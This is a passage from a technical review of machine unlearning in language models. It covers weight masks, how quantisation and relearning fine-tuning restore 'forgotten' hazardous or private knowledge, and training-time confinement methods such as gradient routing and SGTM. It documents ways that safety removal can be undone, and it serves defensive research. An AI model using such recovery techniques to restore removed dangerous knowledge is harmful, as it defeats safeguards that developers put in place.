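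Das and Roy don't know where Qwen stores its hazardous knowledge. Their causal measure identifies components that influence the answer, and some of these may only read out what other components store. Influence was also spread quite widely, with the top fifth of modules accounting for 58 per cent of the total effect in Qwen and 47 per cent in Phi-4-mini. Their result shows that a very small update to influential components can remove much of a model's accuracy on hazardous questions, whether or not the knowledge is stored there.

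### SalUn's mask against a random one

Unlike the studies of language models, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested for equivalence directly. They trained small image classifiers to forget one class of picture, such as cats, using SalUn's random-labelling loss. In separate runs, they updated the half of the weights with the largest forget gradients (SalUn's usual mask), a random half, or all the weights, and kept everything else the same.

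All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class, so Habbati and colleagues looked at the classifier's internal features. In one test, they averaged the features of five pictures from the forgotten class and checked how many other pictures of that class were closer to this average than to those of other classes. On CIFAR-10, 93.2 per cent were closer with SalUn's mask, 93.9 with the random mask and 93.6 with no mask, compared with 41.5 per cent for a classifier retrained without the class. The three unlearned versions were statistically equivalent within 5 percentage points, a margin the researchers had set in advance.

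On CIFAR-100, which has more and finer classes, this test was too noisy to be conclusive. The three versions were again equivalent under a linear probe on the features, differing by at most 0.6 points.

SalUn's masks depended little on the class being removed. On CIFAR-10, masks for two different classes overlapped about as much as a mask for one class overlapped with a mask computed from the retained images, with Jaccard similarities of 0.397 and 0.395, where chance would give 0.333. Before masking, about 92 per cent of the gradient's squared length was already in the last two blocks of layers and the output layer, so every version made most of its changes there.

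Habbati and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the last block and the output layer. Updating only the remaining quarter of the weights could still reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to between 0 and 4 per cent, so forgetting in the output didn't depend on the late layers. The linear probe still recovered the class as well as before. But on CIFAR-100, recovery from the five-picture average was 59.0 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent with SalUn's mask. Training the late layers had moved the class's features to where a retrained classifier would put them, without making the class harder to separate from the others.

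When half of the weights are trainable, a random mask shares about half of its weights with SalUn's, so the two are more likely to give similar results. Habbati and colleagues partly addressed this by testing masks of 10 to 70 per cent on three classes. On CIFAR-10, the differences stayed small and neither mask was consistently better. This is good evidence that SalUn's choice of weights doesn't help remove a class from a small image classifier's internal features. However, they didn't test SalUn's results on privacy attacks or image generators, and a transformer's gradients may not be concentrated in the same way.

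### The missing comparison

The studies use different designs, and none combines all the features needed to isolate the effect of storage on whether forgetting lasts.

| Experiment | Known storage location | Compared with an equal number of other weights | Same forget loss on both sides | Test beyond the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, existing methods | No | Yes | Yes | No |
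| Lee and colleagues, planted knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Relearning |
| Qian and colleagues, planted facts | Yes | Yes, but with a different type of update | Yes | No |
| Qian and colleagues, selection methods | On LACUNA, but not used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habbati and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Internal features |

The results of Lee and colleagues' planted experiment and LACUNA seem to conflict, but both could be right. Training weights that don't store a fact might suppress it just as well, with no more collateral damage, but leave it easier to recover, as in the two-neuron example. Guo and colleagues' relearning test on edited facts doesn't establish whether this happens in language models. They inferred where the facts were stored, and random components did about as well in that test as the ones they had selected.

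An experimenter could answer this question with LACUNA without any new pretraining, because Boglioni and colleagues released the weight masks along with the models. The experimenter would run GradDiff three times, with the same tuning effort each time: on the planted weights, on an equal number of weights outside the mask, and on all weights. They would stop all three runs at the same level of forgetting, fine-tune the resulting models on part of the forget set, and count how many of the other forgotten details came back. If fewer came back after training the planted weights than after the other two runs, where the knowledge is stored would affect how long forgetting lasts, even though it made no difference to the trade-off that Lee and colleagues measured.

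## Whether restricted updates survive rounding and further training

Most of these restrictions protect the model's other abilities by changing the model less, or in fewer ways. But the weights rarely stay the same after unlearning. Companies round them to save memory, and anyone with a copy can train them further. Either step may easily undo a small change.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. The simplest version rounds every weight in a block to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

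rounded weight = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = largest absolute weight in the block / 2ᴺ⁻¹

and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.16, the 4-bit step is 0.02. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.100 to 0.106. Dividing by 0.02 gives 5.3, which rounds to 5, so the stored weight is 0.100 again. With 8 bits the step is 0.00125, the stored weight is 0.10625, and the change survives.

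Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, reported that this happens to whole models. Among methods with a retain term or KL penalty, unlearned models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose at full precision, and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. These are some of their scores for verbatim recall on MUSE:

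| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |

On News, the rounded NPO model recalls almost as much as the rounded original. Rounding also raised its score on retained knowledge from 38.6 to 48.2, so it undid the damage to that knowledge as well as the forgetting. RMU updates only three layers, but rounding still raised its verbatim recall on Books from 14.2 to 50.5.

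### SURE

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer weights. It measures the length of the forget gradient in each module, such as an attention head or an MLP, and trains only the 1 to 10 per cent of modules with the longest gradients. The learning rate is 0.0001, ten times the usual one, which is meant to push weights past the rounding boundaries. Training only the selected modules is meant to limit the damage this does to the model.

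On Books, NPO with SURE had a verbatim recall of 0 before and after 4-bit rounding, but its score for retained knowledge after rounding was 43.2, compared with 53.2 without SURE. Adding SURE to GradDiff reduced the score on a test of general factual knowledge from 6.7 to 0. On News, NPO with SURE had a recall of 23.4 before rounding and 21.1 after, close to the retrained model's 20.8.

The high learning rate is probably the main reason forgetting lasts. Zhang and colleagues tried masks on News that trained between 1 and 50 per cent of modules, and rounding did not restore the knowledge with any of them. Removing the mask while keeping the high rate usually reduced utility, but they tested that version only at full precision. The experiment therefore shows that the mask limits damage to utility, but it doesn't show that the mask makes forgetting last.

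### Rounding during training

Later work seemed at first to confirm that unlearning changes weights too little for the changes to survive rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) found that unlearning left 83 per cent of weights unchanged, and that at 4 bits practically all weights stayed in their old rounding intervals.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the problem to the training software. Many unlearning programs, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, store weights during training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Near 0.1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.0005 apart. A typical step at the usual learning rate is about 0.00001, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value. Because this happens at every step, even a thousand steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged.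 The numbers are closer together near zero, so only weights smaller than about 0.004 can change. In the worst cases, between 83 and 95 per cent of weights stay frozen, and nearly all the forgetting takes place in tiny weights, which some 4-bit formats round to zero or close to it.

Rounding has a different effect when many weights change than it does in the single-weight example. If each weight moves by 0.006 and the starting positions within the rounding intervals are random, about 30 per cent of the weights cross a boundary. Each of those jumps by 0.02, so the average change is still 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the rounding errors largely cancel across a large layer. Small updates therefore normally survive coarse rounding if they are spread over weights of all sizes.

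To test the explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the weights are rounded after each training step. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small updates add up. They used NPO with a retain term on MUSE News and stopped each run before the model forgot everything. 4-bit quantisation raised verbatim recall from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary rounding, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding. Keeping the weights in 32 bits during training worked equally well. Before quantisation, retained knowledge was slightly lower with stochastic rounding, at 36.0 against 39.5.

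Raising the learning rate without any mask also nearly eliminated the recovery in a single-seed test. At the usual rate, 92 per cent of the weights inside SURE's mask did not change. These results suggest that SURE works mainly because its steps are large enough to survive rounding to bfloat16.

The frozen weights act as an accidental update mask, whose effect on utility varies. On TOFU with GradDiff, stochastic rounding lowered the probability Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to retained answers from 86 to 26 per cent, but without it the model had hardly forgotten anything. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, stochastic rounding improved both forgetting and retention. A fair comparison therefore requires retuning the learning rate. Single-GPU runs of OpenUnlearning have the same default, so in some published comparisons between masks, many weights may have been unable to move under either mask.

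Recovery also depends on the 4-bit format. GPTQ, which uses sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored 10 points of verbatim recall when it used one scale for each output channel, but about 2 points or less when each scale covered a smaller block. Zhang and colleagues found substantial recovery with GPTQ but did not report the block size. Yuan and Yuan found no serious recovery on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

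Results for other restricted methods are less worrying. *KUDA*, which uses null-space projection, showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding reduced utility somewhat. Abitante and colleagues recommend merging low-rank adapters into the model before rounding so that forgetting survives. But in their tables, NPO's verbatim recall on Books after full training fell from 54.6 to 41.2 with 4-bit rounding, so there was no recovery for the adapter to prevent. The adapter instead helped preserve retained knowledge, which rounding reduced from 59.7 to 58.1 with the adapter and from 60.1 to 50.2 after full training. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the effect of 4-bit rounding on the same method varied with the data. The score for forgotten knowledge rose by 9.4 points on News and fell by 5.4 on Books.

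### What different relearning tests show

Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates knowledge from the model, from suppression, which only stops the model from expressing it. They suggest that erasing personal data may legally require removal, while suppression may be enough to filter harmful answers. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but add that in practice these methods may only suppress knowledge. Rounding is a useful test of this because it adds no information, so if a rounded model can output a passage again, the passage must have been recoverable from the weights before rounding.

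Relearning tests add information to the model, so what their results mean depends on the training text. Fine-tuning on the forget set is the most direct threat to unlearning, but it shows the model the answers again, so the model could be learning them from scratch. The experimenter therefore needs to compare it with a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns much faster, some trace of the knowledge probably remained. Fine-tuning on the forget set is a good test of how much work it takes to restore the knowledge, but it is poor evidence of whether unlearning removed it.

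An experimenter can avoid that problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on the others, as Guo and colleagues did with athletes and Sondej and Yang did with WMDP. If the facts are independent and the model can again answer questions about the ones it wasn't retrained on, that is strong evidence that they were suppressed. Independence is easier to ensure for invented phone numbers than for biology, where one fact may help a model work out another. If the answers don't return, a different or longer attack might still recover them.

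Unrelated text, such as news articles or school mathematics, contains none of the target knowledge. If training on it restores that knowledge, a customer could accidentally undo the unlearning through ordinary fine-tuning. But multiple-choice accuracy might also rise because unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to answer such questions, and training on any fluent text repaired it. The model would still have kept the facts, but the higher accuracy would be weak evidence of whether unlearning had acted on them in particular.

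### Sharpness-aware unlearning

If relearning is a small movement of the weights, the engineer can look for a place where no small movement restores the knowledge. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this by adapting sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a method developed to make ordinary training generalise better. The unlearned weights θ have to keep the forget loss low even after the worst change δ of limited length:

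minimise over θ: [largest forget loss(θ + δ) with |δ| ≤ ρ] + λ · retain loss(θ).

For small ρ, the worst change points along the unlearning gradient u, because that raises the forget loss fastest:

δ = ρ · u/|u|.

Each step computes u, temporarily moves the weights by δ, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. In the four-weight example, u = (4, −3, 1, 2) has a length of 5.48. With ρ = 0.01, the temporary move is about (0.0073, −0.0055, 0.0018, 0.0037). To first order, the method minimises

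forget loss + ρ · |u|,

so it penalises steepness. A relearning attack that starts in a flat region makes slower progress at first.

The table shows results, in per cent, for Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Accuracy was about 64 per cent before unlearning. The relearning text was a small sample of the forget set.

| Method | MMLU | Biosecurity after unlearning | After 20 texts, one pass | After 20 texts, three passes | After 60 texts, one pass |
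|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 |

SAM clearly slowed relearning with both NPO and GradDiff at similar utility, but relearning on 60 texts still restored most of the knowledge. NPO with SAM also held up better than plain NPO after fine-tuning on unrelated news, mathematics and film-review datasets. Averaging weights from several points in training gave 31 per cent accuracy under the mildest attack, almost as good as SAM, but was much worse than SAM after three passes.

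The gains on MUSE were smaller. After relearning, SAM lowered verbatim recall from 67.5 to 58.4 on Books and from 56.6 to 51.5 on News, where the original model scored 58.3. The radius ρ also needs tuning. On Books, a radius of 0.001 did not reduce verbatim recall after relearning, while 0.1 cut retained knowledge from 34.7 to 23.9.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) addresses rounding and further training together by including 4-bit rounding in a sharpness-aware loss. The method met the paper's standard for durable forgetting in all three runs, while SalUn's mask did so in one of three. No method in the study combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to rounding. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies sharpness-aware unlearning to hallucinations in models that handle both images and text.

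### Smoothness in weights and representations

Yan and colleagues found that NPO with SAM can itself collapse if training runs too long. Their method, PRISM, smooths the model in two spaces. It first trains a probe to distinguish forget text from harmless text, using the original model's vectors z at one layer. The probe also has to classify vectors shifted in the direction that confuses it most,

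z + ε · sign(g),

where g is the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to z and ε is a small constant. This should stop the probe from changing its answer after a slight shift. Unlearning then trains the model to produce vectors for forget text that the fixed probe classes as harmless. PRISM adds this loss to NPO's, applies SAM to the sum, and removes the part of the resulting gradient that lies along the retain gradient.

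These are results on MUSE Books, before and after 100 steps of relearning on samples of the forget set. Both forget scores were 0 before relearning.

| Method | Retained knowledge, before | Retained knowledge, after | Verbatim recall, after | Forgotten knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain term | 30.3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 33.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 32.8 | 60.7 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 63.2 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
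| PRISM without smoothing of weights | 45.6 | 60.5 | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| PRISM without smoothing of representations | 36.5 | 62.5 | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| PRISM without projection | 32.6 | 58.4 | 15.7 | 29.1 |

PRISM preserved the most utility and best prevented the exact text from returning, but knowledge of the books' contents returned about as much as with the other methods. When relearning used a smaller sample, more of this knowledge returned with PRISM (37.5) than with NPO and SAM (33.6). Measuring only verbatim recall would therefore overstate how much PRISM removed.

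Retained knowledge rose sharply in every row, even though the relearning text came from the forget set. Unlearning seems to have suppressed much of the lost retained knowledge too, rather than erasing it, as in the cases where rounding restored it.

### Do masks help when utility is equal?

Restricting updates could make unlearning either more or less durable. Suppose an output has to change by an amount that 100 equally useful weights could produce by moving 0.006 each. If a mask allows only ten of them to change, each has to move 0.06, which is three rounding steps of 0.02 and so more likely to survive rounding. But an attacker can also change the weights that the mask kept fixed. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU is easy to reverse because it changes only layers 5 to 7, while relearning can change the whole model. RMU did resist relearning better when SAM's temporary moves covered layers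 1 to 7 instead of only 5 to 7. The comparison with NPO doesn't show whether the restriction is responsible, though, because RMU also has a different loss, forgot less, and kept 13 points more MMLU accuracy.

Yuan and Yuan provide the best evidence on which weights a mask should include if the forgetting has to survive rounding. They trained the same number of weights under each mask, about 9 per cent of the total, in a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU, using 32-bit arithmetic so that no weight would freeze by accident. When the mask selected weights near zero, 4-bit rounding raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26.2 points. Rounding lowered it by 0.9 points when the mask selected random weights and by 1.5 when it selected large ones. The forgetting therefore survived rounding under a random mask, which makes no attempt to locate the knowledge in the model. However, Yuan and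 Yuan did not match the resulting models on utility.

Among the relearning tests, MUDMAN's ablations come closest to a comparison at equal utility, because every version had to stay within the same limit on damage. Its sign mask improved resistance to relearning, but the ablations did not include a random mask of the same size. Bao and colleagues' masks made forgetting with NPO more durable at nearly equal utility, but the masked model had also forgotten far better before relearning began, and the masks did not bring the same benefit with the "I don't know" loss. LACUNA's leakage results come from a comparison that did not include a random mask or hold utility equal.

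The case for projection is stronger than the case for masking. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, CIR improved both utility and resistance to relearning, so a loss of utility can't explain the greater resistance. An update that does little damage is therefore not necessarily easy to undo. This fits Sondej and Yang's finding that the forgetting CIR achieved before retain loss rose by 0.1 per cent was the part that lasted.

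## Confining knowledge to known parameters during training

All the methods so far start from a trained model, in which the target knowledge could be almost anywhere. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models are not organised in a way that suits extracting a capability afterwards. A developer can instead organise the model during training, using a mask that lets text on a chosen subject change only designated parameters, and then delete those parameters at the end. LACUNA planted its facts with a similar mask and recommends that developers confine sensitive data this way.

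Rounding the weights can't restore a deleted neuron. Deletion also avoids the weakness of a detachable unlearning adapter, which only hides knowledge that the main weights still contain. If training confines the knowledge to removable parameters, a developer can delete them and release the model without that knowledge, provided that little has leaked into the other parameters.

An alternative is data filtering, which leaves unwanted text out of training but depends on finding it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology text, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8 per cent of the training data.

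### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The model computes its predictions as usual, but during backpropagation a mask multiplies the gradient by weights that depend on the text. A weight of 1 lets the gradient through, 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses it.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the data. Their procedure, Expand, Route, Ablate, works as follows:

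1. **Expand.** Add 64 hidden neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On forget stories, the new neurons receive the full gradient. The original neurons in those layers receive a gradient whose weight depends on how typical the token is of forget stories. The weight is 1 for "the", about 0.27 for "bird" and −0.75 for "tree", so the original neurons undergo something like gradient ascent on "tree".
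3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons.
4. **Repair.** Fine-tune briefly on 64 retained stories, because the model has never had to work without the deleted neurons. One or two steps were usually enough.

When the labels covered only some of the forget stories, this procedure raised the loss on forget stories more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. With complete labels, filtering resisted relearning best. Cloud and colleagues also trained a control model with the same added neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons hardly changed the model, so the effect came from the routing.

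Routing raised the loss on retained stories, and routing more text raised it further. The damage is visible in samples such as one where the model, asked to continue a story about a kind girl, wrote of "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

A second experiment used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and much cruder labels. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology texts (by 1.69). After 32 steps of repair on general text and then relearning on two biology texts, the remaining increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on the WMDP texts. Some of this gap may come from the repair, which used only general text. The gap is also small compared with the initial damage.

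### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues improved on gradient routing with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They designate one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in every layer, and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Designated parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Active and updated | Active but not updated |
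| Unlabelled | Active and updated | Active and updated |
| Labelled as safe to keep | Set to zero, not updated | Active and updated |

The last row teaches the model to work without the designated parameters, so SGTM needs no repair training after deletion.

SGTM also changes where the mask acts. Gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues' method, masks the gradient at the neurons' activations. This disrupts training by cutting off the signal to earlier layers, but it doesn't stop the down matrix from learning. That matrix's gradient depends only on the neurons' activations and a signal from later in the network, and the mask changes neither. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. When both methods removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, gradient routing's final losses were like those of a filtered model that had completed only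 20 per cent of its training.

### SGTM against filtering

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7 per cent came from articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows, as a percentage, how much less compute ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

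| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because the discarded articles were replaced with more text on other subjects. SGTM's penalty is 5 per cent relative to ordinary training and about 14 per cent relative to the weak filter with the same budget.

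SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues report that SGTM gave a higher loss on biology than either filter at any given loss on other subjects. But by the end of training the weak filter had removed almost as much biology and harmed related subjects far less, so I would not call this a clear win for SGTM.

Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical here, but argue that larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

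For the relearning test, they fine-tuned every weight on equal parts biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as much training as RMU to recover its biology knowledge. It needed 92 million tokens, equal to about two thirds of the biology text in the original training data, so recovery was close to learning the subject from scratch. Filtered models whose training was stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, took about as long to recover, so SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge doesn't explain its slow recovery. However, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first,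 which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the designated parameters

Under SGTM, unlabelled text can update every weight, so knowledge from a biology article that was missed in labelling could spread through the whole model. Cloud and colleagues propose that the designated parameters absorb most of this knowledge because labelled text has already built useful features there. Those features help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other parameters to correct.

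Suppose a prediction is a + b, where b comes from the designated parameters and a from the rest, and the correct value is 1. With the loss ½(1 − a − b)², the gradient for both a and b is −(1 − a − b). If labelled text has raised b to 0.9 while a is still 0, the gradient's size is 0.1. Unlabelled text then raises each part by 0.05, so deleting b leaves a = 0.05. Under filtering there is no b, and the same text raises a to 1. Without filtering, but with the unlabelled text first, both parts would rise to 0.5, and deleting b at that point would leave a = 0.5.

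Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. By the same definition, a filter leaks 100 per cent of the target text it misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish and English share few words, so they are probably easier to separate than biology and medicine.

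The evidence for the mechanism itself is more mixed. When Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the others, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of these gradients matters as well as their size.

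Absorption can also extend to related words. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one entry of the internal vectors. The tokens most closely aligned with that entry afterwards included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". This is useful if the labels are too narrow, but it also means that deletion can remove related knowledge.

### Larger models and several subjects

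*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own small MLP module in every layer. Text on that subject always updates its module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. A developer can then serve one model with different modules switched on for different users, whereas filtering would need a separate training run for each version.

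The main subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together made up about 1 per cent of the training text. With complete labels, GRAM performed almost as well as filtering in an 800-million-parameter model. So did a simpler method, which trains a model without the sensitive text and then adds a low-rank adapter for each subject. The adapters worked less well when several were active at once.

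GRAM's clearest advantage came when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. They scored each model by the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. On the sensitive subjects, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85 because those methods treated the unlabelled text as ordinary text. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they have not tested that explanation directly.

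GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of ordinary training as models grew. The relearning test used the same 0.5 million tokens per subject at every size, so it was a weaker test for larger models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. A change in how they accumulated gradients inflated GRAM's score for retained virology at the largest size.

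### What the developer must decide in advance

The developer has to choose the categories before training. If someone later asks for their data to be erased, or an unforeseen danger emerges, no designated parameters hold the relevant knowledge. Two related methods use finer divisions. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) assigns neurons to each repeated passage by an identifier instead of a topic, though isolation weakens when copies of a passage have inconsistent identifiers. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, isolates many individual facts, but Roland and colleagues note that it does so at a single model size.

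Developers must also decide early how many parameters to designate. The web post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* warns that if there are too few, the model will store some of the knowledge elsewhere. Strict masking can also leave the model poor at the subject even before deletion. At that stage, SGTM's Wikipedia model did only as well on biology as an ordinarily trained model would with 85 per cent less compute. Looser masking with more designated neurons cut this compute shortfall to 30 per cent, but it also lowered the shortfall after deletion from 99 per cent to 88. A developer who wants to offer trusted users a full model that is better at the subject therefore has to accept weaker removal for everyone else.

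The method can't remove knowledge from an existing model, because that knowledge is already spread through the model's weights. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to finished models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only to confine behaviour that the models learn during further training.

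Even a new model can't cleanly lose knowledge that overlaps heavily with what it needs to keep, and a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which took part in the GRAM research, has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.
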